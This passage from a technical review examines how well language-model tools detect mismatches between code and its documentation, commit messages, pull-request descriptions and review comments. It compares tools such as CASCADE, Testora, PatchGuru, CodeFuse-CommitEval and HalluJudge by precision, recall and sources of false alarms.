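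### What causes the false alarms

Xu and colleagues sorted the 256 wrong reports by cause. The largest group, 48%, came from wrong reasoning about the code or the text. For instance, the documentation of a function in Tesseract mentions that the function works with another routine, KDWalk. The model treated this background information as a description of what the function should do, and reported that the function didn't do it.

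Another 35% arose because the model's input didn't include a function that the code calls. In the Python library Requests, the docstring of `main()` describes the function as printing "the bug information as JSON". The code calls another function, `info()`, and prints the result as JSON. DocPrism reported that the code doesn't explicitly handle bug information, because nothing in `main()` shows what `info()` returns.

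Under-promises that the filter missed made up 10%. In the remaining 7%, the model interpreted the text and the code correctly but failed to match them. For example, one function's documentation mentioned expiring the current client, and the code did this by setting the client to `undefined`. The model reported that the code "only" set it to `undefined`.

More context could most directly prevent the second group of wrong reports. If the model were given `info()`, there would be no reason for it to flag `main()`. Removing all 89 of these reports and changing nothing else would raise the share of correct reports from 58% to 68%. The gain would be greatest in Python, where unseen functions caused 55% of the wrong reports, and smallest in Java, where they caused 21%.

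However, adding a lot of context may not have this effect. *CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a checker that runs tests, also evaluates plain prompts that ask GPT-4.1 mini whether code and documentation are consistent. The data included 71 Java methods with documentation errors that developers later fixed, along with the 71 corrected versions. Adding the whole class to the prompt mostly made the model report fewer inconsistencies, both real and false. The false-alarm rate fell from 58% to 36%, but recall also fell, from 67% to 46%, so precision hardly changed (0.53 and 0.55).

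A checker can also look up only the context it needs. *READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) uses language-model agents to search a project for facts that contradict its README files and guides. For example, after a commit to Linux renamed a field from `mmap` to `mmap_prepare`, an agent searched the documentation for related terms and found a guide with the old name. A second agent checks facts outside the project, such as which features an external package supports. On 6,000 recent commits from six projects, the tool found 244 real documentation errors with a precision of 75%. This precision is higher than DocPrism's, but the extra context may not be the reason, because the task is different and READU uses a further model call to reject weak alerts.

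More context is unlikely to prevent most of the reasoning errors. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, asked five models whether solutions to short programming exercises met their descriptions. The exercises are largely self-contained, so the models could see almost all the relevant code. Yet when asked for only a yes or no, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval solutions. Across all five models, the most common reason given for wrong rejections was a supposed error in the logic (48.2%), followed by requirements that the description didn't contain (14.1%).

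### Rewording the question

The answer also depends on how the question is worded. One of the methods that Kiecker and colleagues studied, `startsWithAny` from Apache Commons Lang, was documented as ignoring case, although "HELLO" and "hell" don't match. GPT-4.1 mini usually answered no when asked whether the code and documentation were inconsistent, but it sometimes also answered no when asked whether they were consistent. In one case it even gave the right reason for the inconsistency, by guessing how the underlying comparison works.

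Kiecker and colleagues then asked the model both questions about their whole dataset, without the extra class context. Half of the descriptions in the balanced set are inconsistent, compared with 10% in the other set, which they consider more realistic.

| Question | Recall | False-alarm rate, balanced set | False-alarm rate, 10% set | Precision, balanced set | Precision, 10% set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
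| Are they consistent? | 67% | 58% | 42% | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| Is there an inconsistency? | 54% | 42% | 53% | 0.56 | 0.10 |

Neither question did much better than chance, which would give a precision of 0.50 on the balanced set and 0.10 on the 10% set. Kiecker and colleagues read the model's explanations and concluded that a question about consistency leads it to flag style or missing error handling, while a question about inconsistency leads it to look for a specific mistake. This fits the results on the balanced set, where the question about inconsistency caused fewer false alarms, but not those on the 10% set, where it caused more. Shi and colleagues describe the opposite bias, in which a model asked to confirm consistency misses subtle problems and a model asked to find inconsistencies reports false problems. It is therefore not safe to assume that either wording is stricter.

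Even the correct flags often seem to have been correct by luck. For the errors the model had caught, Kiecker and colleagues checked whether it accepted the corrected documentation. It did so in only 26% of cases when asked about consistency and 37% when asked about inconsistency. In the other cases it flagged both versions, so it was probably responding to something other than the real error.

Asking a model to explain its verdict and repair the code can make it stricter. In the 2026 tests by Jin and Chen, GPT-4o's false-alarm rate on HumanEval rose from 26.2% to 58.5% when it had to explain its verdict, and to 73.2% when it also had to fix any code it rejected. Over the same three prompts, the share of faulty solutions it accepted fell from 2.4% to zero. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's false-alarm rate rose much less, from 26.2% to 36.0%. A checker that explains its warnings to help developers may therefore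 also produce more false warnings.

DCIChecker prompts a language model to judge whether a description is consistent with the code, then prompts it with the reverse question. If the answers conflict, a third prompt is used to decide between the two explanations. Shi and colleagues report that this improved precision and recall. The checker flagged 9.93% of 19,200 tool descriptions, a far smaller share than plain prompts flagged in Xu and colleagues' tests, though the two sets of text are hard to compare.

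In *METAMON*, Lee, An and Yoo (2025) did something similar with GPT-3.5, a much older model. They asked it whether a recorded result of running a method matched the documentation, and then whether the opposite result did, since a reliable model should give opposite answers. The first question alone was close to useless for finding inconsistencies, but combining the answers gave a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.48 on a balanced set with artificial bugs.

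Simple voting helped less in the work of Kiecker and colleagues. They combined four versions of the prompt, using each of two questions with and without the whole class. Requiring three of the four versions to indicate an inconsistency gave a precision of 0.61 on the balanced set and 0.17 on the 10% set. Several prompts to the same model can produce the same mistake, which voting can't remove.

### Newer models

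There is little evidence on whether better models would make these precautions unnecessary. Xu and colleagues repeated three versions of their test with GPT-4.1. When instructed not to report under-promises, GPT-4.1 flagged 82–91% of functions, depending on the language, compared with 91–97% for Llama. It flagged 47–60% with labels, summaries and a filter, and 17–24% with DocPrism's separate questions. The method therefore reduces the flag rate for both models.

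With DocPrism's questions, GPT-4.1 flagged slightly more functions than Llama in every language. It may have found more real errors or raised more false alarms. Xu and colleagues didn't check whether GPT-4.1's flags were correct, so the precision of 0.63 applies only to Llama.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this test with a model released in 2026. The newest models with results on related tasks date from 2025. One of them, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, wrongly rejected 58.5% of the correct solutions in MBPP, another set of exercises, when Jin and Chen asked for only a yes or no. MBPP's descriptions are very short, so some of those rejections may reflect real ambiguity. *SciCoQA* (2026) tests whether models, including GPT-5, can find discrepancies between a different kind of text, scientific papers, and the accompanying code. Current models are much better at programming than Llama 3.1 or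 GPT-4.1 and may well reason better about what a function does. That could reduce the largest group of false alarms, but a stronger model would still have to guess what `info()` returns if the prompt didn't include the code.

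## Checking a description by running the code

A checker that runs the program can call `info()` to get its actual result, but it also needs an expected result to compare it with. @tComment could derive expected results only from comments about null values, but newer tools use a language model to derive them from any text.

### How CASCADE works

CASCADE, the checker that Kiecker and colleagues built, never asks a model whether the text and the code agree. It works in five steps:

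1. A model reads a method's documentation and lists the behaviour it describes, usually in the form "if this condition holds, then this happens".
2. The model writes a test for each item. The prompt includes the rest of the class, so the tests can use its other methods.
3. CASCADE runs the tests on the real code. If they don't compile, the model gets up to three attempts to repair them. If they still don't compile, or if they all pass, CASCADE gives no warning.
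4. If a test fails, the model receives the class with the method's body removed and writes a new body from the documentation.
5. CASCADE runs the same tests on the new code. It gives a warning only if at least one test fails on the real code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse.

Steps 4 and 5 are needed because a failed test has two possible explanations. Either the code doesn't do what the documentation says, or the model misread the documentation when it wrote the test. If new code written from the same documentation passes the test, the first explanation becomes more likely.

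The method `startsWithAny`, whose documentation wrongly said that it ignores case, shows how this works. It checks whether a string starts with any of several prefixes. The table shows some possible tests, adapted from the paper:

| Test | Real code | New code | What CASCADE concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "HELLO World!" with the prefix "hell" should give true | Fails | Passes | Evidence of an inconsistency |
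| "hello world!" with "h", "he" and "world" should give false | Fails | Fails | The test is probably wrong (the model thought that all the prefixes had to match), so ignore it |
| "Hello" with "a" should give false | Passes | Passes | No evidence either way |
| The same test, if the new code always returns true by mistake | Passes | Fails | The new code is unreliable, so give no warning |

In the paper, the second test uses the string "Hello world!" with a capital H, and Kiecker and colleagues expect the test to fail on the real code. It would actually pass, because the real method is case-sensitive, so none of the prefixes match and it returns false. The new code ignores case, so it would return true and fail the test. CASCADE would then withhold its correct warning about `startsWithAny`, because one test that passes on the real code and fails on the new code is enough to cancel a warning.

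### Results on known and new inconsistencies

To build a test set, Kiecker and colleagues read 4,474 commits from 28 Java projects, all mentioning "Javadoc", the Java format for documentation comments. They looked for commits in which a developer had corrected a false statement in a method's documentation without changing the method. They found 107 such methods and got 71 of them to compile. The 814 consistent pairs are the 71 corrected versions and 743 other methods from the same classes, whose documentation they assumed to be accurate.

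The next table gives the results on the 71 inconsistent methods and their corrected versions. (The paper's counts add up to 70 and 72, not 71 of each.)

| When CASCADE warns | Right warnings | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any test fails on the real code | 41 | 27 | 0.60 | 59% |
| A failed test also passes on the new code | 17 | 3 | 0.85 | 24% |
| In addition, no test does the reverse | 15 | 2 | 0.88 | 21% |

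Running tests alone did not make the warnings reliable. Methods received 8.4 tests on average, and about two of them failed on both the real code and the new code, so the model probably wrote many wrong tests. Checking the tests against new code removed most false alarms, but also more than half of the correct warnings. Most misses happened because the tests didn't compile or none of them tested the false statement.

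Kiecker and colleagues compared CASCADE with the prompts described in the last section and with two trained detectors, C4RLLaMA and DocChecker. The 10% set again has nine consistent methods for each inconsistent one.

| Checker | Recall | Precision, balanced set | Precision, 10% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASCADE | 21% | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| At least three of four prompts agree | 37% | 0.61 | 0.17 |
| C4RLLaMA, one line at a time | 41% | 0.53 | 0.13 |
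| DocChecker, one line at a time | 96% | 0.49 | 0.10 |

C4RLLaMA was less prone to flag everything in this test than in the one by Xu and colleagues, but it was no more useful. Given whole documentation comments, it flagged 31% of the inconsistent methods and 37% of their corrected versions. CASCADE was much better at telling the versions apart, accepting the corrected documentation for 87% of the inconsistencies it caught.

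CASCADE raised 31 false alarms on the 814 consistent pairs, a false-alarm rate of 3.8%. Some of these alarms may have been real inconsistencies, since nobody had confirmed that the 743 extra methods were accurate. CASCADE's recall may also be lower in practice, because the test set excludes the 36 methods that Kiecker and colleagues could not compile.

They also ran versions of CASCADE on current Java, C# and Rust projects, mainly with GPT-4o mini, an older model. In nine projects with 7,756 eligible methods, CASCADE gave 74 warnings, of which 30 were right (41%). They considered 17 of these too minor to report and sent the other 13 to the developers, who have since fixed 10. The true precision may be lower, because these figures leave out 25 other projects they checked.

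Some of the new inconsistencies were errors in the code, not the documentation. For example, the C# library Bogus has a method that generates a random whole number between a minimum and a maximum. A rounding error made the method crash in a test with a very high minimum.

### When the test and the new code share a misreading

CASCADE depends on the model not misreading the documentation in the same way twice. Suppose the documentation of an upload function reads "Tries again up to 3 times if the upload fails". The model might take this to mean one attempt and three more, write a test that requires four calls to `send`, and then write new code that makes four. If the programmer counted the first attempt as one of the three, the real code makes only three calls. The test fails on the real code and passes on the new code, so CASCADE gives a warning, although the programmer might consider the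 documentation correct.

Such agreement is quite likely, because the same model writes both the test and the new code. Kiecker and colleagues traced both false alarms on the balanced set to this cause. In each case, the documentation left something open and the model filled the gap the same way in the test and the code. They saw something similar in other projects, where the documentation didn't specify which exception a method throws for invalid input and CASCADE expected a different exception from the one the real code throws.

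However, a warning can also be useful when the model has filled a gap in the description. In RustQuant, a Rust library for finance, the documentation of `set_value` described the function as setting a value but omitted that it returns the difference between the new value and the old one. The generated tests checked that it returned the new value. A programmer could easily make the same assumption, so the omission was misleading and the maintainers fixed it. Such a warning is therefore right if a human reader would have drawn the same conclusion as the model.

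The new code can also share a mistake with the real code. The real `startsWithAny` calls a helper method, `startsWith`, which is case-sensitive. The model has access to the rest of the class, so it might call the same helper in its new version. The correct test would then fail on both versions, and CASCADE would miss the inconsistency.

### Asking a model about recorded behaviour

METAMON, the tool by Lee and colleagues, also runs the code, but uses a model to make the final judgment. A program called EvoSuite generates inputs for a Java method and records the outputs as tests. These tests pass by construction, since their expected outputs come from the current code. The model then judges whether each recorded result fits the documentation.

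In one example, a method extracts the package name from a class name. For the input "line.separator" it should return "line", but an artificial bug in the version Lee and colleagues used made it return "ine". EvoSuite recorded "ine" as the expected result, and the model had to detect that this contradicted the documentation.

The model judges both the recorded test and its opposite, which states that the result is not "ine". For each, it answers "correct", "incorrect" or "undecidable", and METAMON repeats both questions *n* times. An answer that supports the documentation counts as +1, one that contradicts it as −1 and "undecidable" as 0. The consistency score is:

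score = (sum for the recorded test + sum for its opposite) / 2*n*

If the model answers three times that "ine" is incorrect, then twice that "not ine" is correct and once that it can't decide, the score is (−3 − 2) / 6, or about −0.83, which strongly suggests an inconsistency.

Unlike with a plain prompt, the model doesn't need to predict what the code returns. But EvoSuite chooses inputs to run as much of the code as possible, without using the documentation. No branch in `startsWithAny` depends on capital letters, so EvoSuite might never try "HELLO" with "hell". CASCADE is more likely to try this pair because it starts from the words "case insensitive".

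METAMON's precision of 0.72 is also hard to compare with CASCADE's 0.88. Lee and colleagues took their 9,482 pairs of tests and documentation from methods whose documentation clearly described the inputs and the result. This test set also relies on artificial bugs, and Kiecker and colleagues object that such bugs can produce code no programmer would write.

### Running a pull request before and after

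CASCADE and METAMON check one version of the code, but a pull request describes a change. Pradel (2025), in *Testora*, compares the program's behaviour before and after the change in three steps:

1. A model, GPT-4o mini, reads the diff and writes up to 40 short test programs that call the changed code and print the results.
2. Testora builds both versions of the project and runs each test on both. It discards tests that fail on both versions, as well as differences that disappear when it runs the test again.
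3. For each remaining difference, the model reads the test, the two outputs, the diff and everything the developers wrote about the pull request. It then judges whether they intended the difference.

The last step uses five questions. The model must say whether the difference is important, whether randomness could explain it, whether the test uses only public functions, whether its inputs are valid and whether the difference matches the developer's intention. Testora gives a warning only if all five answers point to an unintended change. When Pradel tested only the last question on 164 labelled differences, precision was 24% and recall was 91%. With all five questions, precision was 58% and recall was 60%. (The paper's summary gives 55% and 67%.)

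One pull request to SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, described adding support for other array types to the function `differential_entropy`. For the same 14 numbers, the function returned 2.3588 before the change and 2.5285 after it. Nothing in the description suggested that the result should change, and SciPy's developers confirmed and fixed the bug.

Across four Python projects, Pradel found 30 pull requests with unintended changes in behaviour. Nineteen introduced a bug and 11 accidentally fixed one. Thirteen of the new bugs were still present, so he reported them. Developers confirmed 11 and fixed nine. Checking a pull request took 12.3 minutes on average, mostly to build the project and run the tests, and the model cost $0.003.

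All 30 are under-promises, meaning that the code did something the description left out. For example, one pull request described as a "minor refactor" also fixed a function's wrong output. DocPrism deletes such findings, but Testora can keep them because it considers only details that change what the program prints, and there are far fewer of these. In a separate run on 525 pull requests, Testora found a difference in behaviour in only 100.

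### Promised changes that never happened

Testora can't detect a promised change that the code doesn't make. If a pull request claims to fix a crash but the program still crashes in the same way, Testora has no difference in behaviour to judge.

*PatchGuru* (Le-Cong, Le and colleagues, 2026) has a model turn the description into explicit checks on both versions of the code. The checks cover what must stay the same, what must change and what the new version must add. For example, "raise the retry limit from 1 to 5" would become a check that the old code retries once and the new code five times. If the old code fails a check, PatchGuru assumes the model has misunderstood something and asks it to repair the check. If the new code fails, a model reviews the evidence and decides whether to warn.

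For example, a pull request to Marshmallow, a Python library for converting data, was supposed to make it accept web-style addresses for local files. The new version accepted addresses that began with "file://" but still rejected "FILE://". The old version had rejected both, so comparing the two versions on "FILE://" showed no difference. PatchGuru caught the error because one of its checks required the new version to accept the address.

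Le-Cong and colleagues ran both tools with GPT-5 mini on 400 merged pull requests from the four projects that Pradel had used. Each pull request changed a single function.

| Tool | Warnings | Right | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuru | 39 | 24 | 0.62 |
| Testora | 22 | 7 | 0.32 |

Of PatchGuru's 24 findings, 17 were attributed to the code and seven to the description. In one of the seven, a pandas pull request was described as enabling a way of selecting data, but the method worked only if the data had whole-number labels. PatchGuru took 8.9 minutes and cost about $0.07 per pull request.

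PatchGuru still depends heavily on the model's judgement. Without the final review, it would have given 195 warnings with an estimated precision of 0.13. Even with the review, it gave 15 false alarms. In eight of these, the new code did fail the check, but only on inputs that the function would never receive in practice.

Le-Cong and colleagues also tested the review feature of OpenAI's Codex CLI. On 40 pull requests where PatchGuru had found no error, Codex raised 23 warnings, only two of them right. Choosing the pull requests this way makes the comparison unfair to Codex. On the 24 where PatchGuru had found an error, 12 of Codex's 23 warnings were right. Extrapolating from both samples to all 400 pull requests gives about 240 warnings, about 30 of them right. Codex would then have a precision of only about 0.13, but it might find slightly more errors than PatchGuru. The estimate is rough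 because it depends on two correct warnings in the larger group, where PatchGuru found no error.

### What running the code cannot check

Running the code shows what a program does, but not why somebody changed it. In the Doris example, a test could confirm that removing the debugging line changed the result of `bytes_appended`, but not why the developer removed it.

Running the code also can't check claims about readability. "Clean up the retry logic" implies that the program should behave as before. A before-and-after test can check that, but not whether the new code is easier to read. Tests can't check most claims about comments, manuals or file names either, because editing these usually doesn't change the program's behaviour. Testora skips pull requests that change only documentation or tests, and those that change more than three main source files. These and its other filters excluded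 749 of 1,274 pull requests.

Code that won't build can't be tested, and old versions often need outside packages that are no longer available. Even when the project builds, the checker may fail to produce a working test. PatchGuru failed to produce usable checks for 64 of the 400 pull requests, in about half of those cases because running the code produced errors it couldn't repair. CASCADE gives no warning when its tests don't compile, so a user can't tell from the verdict whether the documentation passed the tests or was never tested.

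Passing tests are weaker evidence than a failed one. A failed test gives developers an example they can run, although they still have to decide whether the expected result was reasonable. Passing tests cover only a few inputs, and CASCADE missed 79% of the known inconsistencies.

The upload commit shows that a test can catch one inconsistency and miss another. Its message was "Retry failed uploads up to 5 times and add tests". A test could replace `send` with a stand-in that always fails, count the calls and find three retries instead of five. The same test would probably miss the removed timeout, because a stand-in that fails immediately never makes the program wait. To detect that change, the stand-in would have to record the arguments it receives or not reply at all. A model would have no reason to write such a test from the message alone, but it might if it had also read the diff.

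## Commit messages compared with their diffs

Most of the evidence comes from comments and documentation. For commit messages, the main test is CodeFuse-CommitEval, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025 and describe as the first benchmark for the task. A model receives a message and a diff and decides whether they agree, without building or running the project. On average, six models caught about 64% of the false messages and wrongly flagged about 14% of the true ones. The paper reports these rates with their labels swapped, as its tables show.

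### How the test set was made

Zhang and colleagues drew 50,000 commits at random from ApacheCM, a collection of commits from Apache projects. The language model Claude Sonnet 4 then falsified each message using one of the seven rules described earlier. It chose a rule that suited the message, since a file name can't be swapped in a message that names no file. If several rules were suitable, it chose the one it had used least. This produced 49,949 false messages.

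Some of the developers' messages might have been wrong already, and some of the falsified ones might still have been true. Claude therefore also filtered the set. It wrote its own message for each commit from the diff alone, and compared it with the other two:

- An original message stayed in the set only if it meant the same as Claude's message.
- A falsified message stayed only if Claude's message agreed with the original and disagreed with the falsified version.

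This left 32,160 true messages (64% of the originals) and 19,967 false ones (40% of the falsified messages).

The filter makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes hard cases. Suppose a developer raises a retry limit and writes "Stop losing uploads on slow connections". Claude, given only the diff, might write "Raise the retry limit from 1 to 3". If Claude then classifies the two messages as different in meaning, the filter removes the developer's message, even though a checker in real use would encounter it and could easily flag it by mistake. The filter also removes falsified messages that are subtle enough to match Claude's own summary. A language model has already classified most of the remaining pairs correctly, so these pairs are probably easier than usual for other language models.

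If a developer had written a false message, Claude's version would probably have disagreed with it, so the filter also removes most natural errors. Every message labelled false in the set is artificial. The hand check covered 700 falsified messages, and the paper reports no such check of the 32,160 labelled true. If any of those are actually false, a correct warning about them would be counted as a false alarm.

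The commits are also small. Messages average 85 characters, and diffs average 36 lines in 2.6 files.

### The published rates are the wrong way round

Zhang and colleagues tested six openly available models. They asked a model each question five times and took the majority verdict. The basic prompt lists things to consider, including whether the message leaves out important changes, and provides the diff without surrounding code.

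The paper defines recall as the share of false messages that a model catches. It reports an average recall of 85.95% and an average specificity of 63.8%, and concludes that the models are better at detecting inconsistent commits than consistent ones.

Another table in the paper gives the share of false messages that each model caught, separately for each falsifying rule. Multiplying these shares by the number of messages gives an overall rate. Here is the calculation for gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with the average for all six models alongside:

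| What the rule falsified | False messages | Share caught by gpt-oss-20B | Number caught | Average share, six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File name | 189 | 90.48% | 171 | 73% |
| Component | 5,242 | 88.42% | 4,635 | 69% |
| Function name | 381 | 83.20% | 317 | 61% |
| Operation | 6,856 | 75.38% | 5,168 | 66% |
| Feature added | 4,140 | 95.80% | 3,966 | 66% |
| Feature missing | 176 | 81.25% | 143 | 64% |
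| Purpose | 2,983 | 52.23% | 1,558 | 47% |
| All | 19,967 | **79.92%** | 15,958 | 64% |

In the paper's main results, gpt-oss-20B has a recall of 89.14% and a specificity of 79.92%. The figure labelled "specificity" is therefore the share of false messages the model caught. The same calculation gives 22.08% for Llama-3.1-8B and 85.08% for Kimi-K2, which also match their published specificity to two decimal places, and it works for the other three models too.

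The published accuracy confirms the swap. If gpt-oss-20B passed 89.14% of the 32,160 true messages and caught 79.92% of the 19,967 false ones, it gave 44,625 correct verdicts, for an accuracy of 85.61%, the same figure the paper reports. With the rates reversed, accuracy would be 83.45%. A likely cause is that the prompt asks the models to answer "consistent: true" or "consistent: false", and the scoring software may have counted "true" as the positive result.

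Precision has to be recalculated too, because the published figure is the share of *passed* messages that are true. gpt-oss-20B correctly flagged 15,958 messages and wrongly flagged about 3,493, so its precision for false messages is 15,958 / 19,451, or 0.82. Accuracy is the same whether true or false messages are treated as the positive class. The next table gives the recalculated figures for every model.

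| Model | Recall (false messages caught) | False-alarm rate (true messages flagged) | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 80% | 11% | 0.82 | 86% |
| Kimi-K2 | 85% | 17% | 0.75 | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 73% | 11% | 0.81 | 83% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 60% | 15% | 0.71 | 75% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63% | 18% | 0.68 | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 12% | 0.54 | 63% |

These precision figures apply to a set in which 38% of the messages are false, and they would fall if fewer were.

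The correction contradicts some of what Zhang and colleagues write about individual models. Llama-3.1-8B flagged only 16% of all messages and missed 78% of the false ones, although they write that it calls too many commits inconsistent. Kimi-K2, which they credit with few false alarms, had the second-highest false-alarm rate and caught the most false messages. The correction also fits another of the paper's results, that all six models misjudged the same 1,507 commits, 1,272 of which had false messages.

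A false-alarm rate of 14% is low compared with the tests by Xu and colleagues, in which plain prompts flagged at least 82% of functions. Comparing a short message with a short diff may be easier than comparing documentation with a whole function. The filter probably helped too. Models tend to flag omissions, and Claude's own summary would often have mentioned what a developer left out, so many incomplete but accurate messages never reached the test. Nobody has measured how much either factor matters, but a project that ran the same models on all its messages should expect more false alarms.

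### Which false messages get through

False purposes were the hardest to detect. gpt-oss-20B caught 52% of them, Kimi-K2 caught 67%, and the average model caught 47%. The diff often contains nothing to contradict a false reason, as in the Apache Doris commit. Even so, gpt-oss-20B flagged only 11% of true messages, so many of the invented purposes must have been implausible enough to notice.

The model gpt-oss-20B missed a quarter of the commit messages that named the wrong operation, even though such errors should be easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues argue that a message saying "add" is obviously false if the diff shows a deletion. Some words, such as "add" and "update", overlap in meaning, but only four of the 100 messages checked by hand were still true, so this overlap explains only a few of the misses.

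The models differed most on invented features, over-promises such as the "add tests" in the upload commit. gpt-oss-20B caught 96% of them, Mistral-Small 45% and Llama 17%. gpt-oss-20B caught 81% of omissions, but there were only 176 examples. None of the rules falsifies a number, so the test can't show whether a model would notice that the upload message says 5 retries and the code has 3.

### Examples, context and step-by-step reasoning

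Zhang and colleagues also tried three additions to the basic prompt: two worked examples, 20 lines of code around each change, and instructions to reason step by step. The swapped rates also reverse some of their conclusions about these additions. Each cell below gives the share of false messages caught, then the share of true messages flagged.

| Prompt | gpt-oss-20B | Kimi-K2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
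| Basic | 80% / 11% | 85% / 17% | 22% / 12% |
| With two examples | 75% / 6% | 78% / 9% | 36% / 19% |
| With surrounding code | 78% / 9% | 83% / 15% | 28% / 19% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 78% / 9% | 92% / 22% | 70% / 46% |

Showing the models examples made five of the six more lenient. These five raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer false messages, while Llama became stricter. Accuracy rose slightly for all six, partly because most messages in the set are true and a lenient model gets more of those right. The choice of examples may explain the change. In the one that showed an inconsistency, the message described a new sorting algorithm, but the diff only made a text comparison case-insensitive. This could have led models to flag only mismatches that obvious. That would fit the Apache Weex case, in which all the models accepted a wrong object name once given the examples.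 It would also explain why the number of false messages that every model missed rose from 1,272 to 1,737. Zhang and colleagues attribute that rise partly to the uneven mix of error types.

This leniency could still suit a team that wants few false alarms, because the precision of gpt-oss-20B rises from 0.82 to 0.88 when it is given examples.

Adding **surrounding code** to the prompt also made the same five models more likely to judge a message consistent with its diff. The effect was weaker than that of the examples for four of them, but Mistral-Small caught only 45% of the false messages, down from 60% with the basic prompt and 53% with examples. Kiecker and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added a whole class to their prompt. The paper concludes that context helps larger models, but accuracy rose by less than one percentage point for gpt-oss-20B and Kimi-K2, and fell slightly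 for DeepSeek-V3.1.

Step-by-step reasoning has no consistent effect. According to the paper, it improves precision and specificity but lowers recall. In the corrected direction, Kimi-K2 and Llama caught more false messages but also raised more false alarms. Kimi-K2 caught 82% of the false purposes, up from 67%, but its overall precision fell from 0.75 to 0.72. More than half of Llama's warnings were wrong. Three of the other models caught fewer false messages, and DeepSeek-V3.1 hardly changed.

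### Errors that models make on their own

Claude falsified the messages in CodeFuse-CommitEval on purpose. *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation* (Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam, 2025) instead studied unintended errors in models' descriptions of diffs. A *hallucination* is content in a model's output that conflicts with its input or has no basis in it. For example, one generated message described a fix for version 3 of a protocol, but the diff added support for versions below 3. The message has the right topic and number, so a reader has to check the condition in the code to find the error.

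The study used three fairly small models that Liu and colleagues had trained for the task: CCT5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each generated commit messages for 268 diffs and review comments for 264 others. (A review comment tells the author of a change about a possible problem.) Two annotators classified the results. Depending on the model, 14–22% of the commit messages and 43–47% of the review comments contained hallucinations. An incomplete message didn't count as a hallucination, so these figures exclude under-promises.

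In two pilot rounds, the annotators' kappa for commit messages was only 0.30 and then 0.38. It reached 0.96 after they discussed their disagreements, which shows that they could reach consensus but not that two people working alone would choose the same label. They also marked up to 16% of a model's commit messages as "unsure", typically because checking a claim would have required knowledge from outside the diff.

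Liu and colleagues then tested 26 automatic scores as detectors. None of them asks a model for a verdict:

- Two, including the word-overlap score BLEU, compare the generated text with the developer's own message.
- Three measure the similarity between the generated text and the code.
- Nine measure how sure a model is of each word in the text.
- Twelve trace how strongly each generated word depends on the changed lines, the unchanged lines, the input as a whole or the words before it.

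They report the results as *AUC*, the probability that a score ranks a random hallucinated message above a random sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best single score for commit messages, a measure of similarity to the code, reached only 0.62. Unexpectedly, messages more similar to the code were more likely to be hallucinated. BLEU had an AUC of 0.35, which becomes 0.65 if low scores are treated as the sign of hallucination. That is slightly better, but BLEU needs a second, trustworthy message for comparison, which a checker rarely has.

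Combining several scores that need no human-written message raised the AUC to 0.75. The most useful scores included the models' confidence and how much the text depended on changed lines. The resulting yes-or-no verdicts were still poor, with an accuracy of 78.9%. A detector that never gave a warning would have an accuracy of 76.0%, because the published percentages imply that about 469 of 617 messages were sound once vague and uncertain ones are left out. The combined score might be useful for deciding which messages to read first, but not for rejecting them automatically.

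### HalluJudge at Atlassian

The software company Atlassian uses an AI tool to write review comments on its pull requests. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a second language model to check such comments against the diff before developers see them. The check is much the same as for change descriptions, though review comments serve a different purpose. The models were more recent than those in CodeFuse-CommitEval.

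HalluJudge treats a comment C as a set of claims c₁, c₂, … and asks whether the diff D supports each one:

Hallucination(C, D) = 1 if D fails to support at least one claim in C, and 0 otherwise

A partly correct claim counts as unsupported. For example, one comment recommended calling `isPresent()` on the result of a function. This works only if the result is an `Optional`, a Java container that may or may not hold a value. But the diff called `.length()` on the same result. An `Optional` has no `.length()` method, so the result must have been ordinary text. HalluJudge rejected the comment based on this evidence.

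Tantithamthavorn and colleagues compared four prompts. With the direct prompt, the model scores how well the diff supports a comment, from 0 (fully supported) to 4 (completely unsupported). Another prompt adds five examples, and a third sets out steps for tracing each claim to the diff. The longest, called "tree of thoughts", has the model argue that the comment is supported, argue that it isn't, match each claim to lines of the diff, and check whether the comment goes beyond what the diff can show. The model then weighs the results.

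The test set contained 143 comments on 97 pull requests. Human annotators judged 32 of them to be hallucinated comments, with inter-annotator agreement (kappa) of 0.78 to 0.84.

| Prompt | Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree of thoughts | Gemini 3 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | $0.014 |
| Direct | Gemini 3 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.82 | $0.009 |
| Tree of thoughts | GPT-5.1 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.76 | $0.011 |
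| Direct | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.75 | $0.004 |
| With five examples | GPT-5.1 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.67 | about $0.005 |

The F1 of 0.85 and the cost of $0.009 in the paper's abstract come from different prompts. Averaging the scores from all four prompts gave an F1 of 0.81 with Gemini 3, so voting didn't help here either.

The scores fit an average over hallucinated and sound comments, weighted by the number of each, and probably don't describe hallucinated comments alone. Recall for the 32 hallucinated comments can't be 0.85, because catching 27 gives 0.84 and catching 28 gives 0.88. The F1 in the last row also doesn't match the precision and recall beside it, which would give 0.69. A judge that caught 21 of the 32 hallucinated comments and wrongly flagged 10 of the 111 sound ones would score 0.85 on all three averaged measures, but its precision and recall for hallucinated comments would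 be only about two-thirds. A judge that accepted every comment would have an averaged recall of 0.78.

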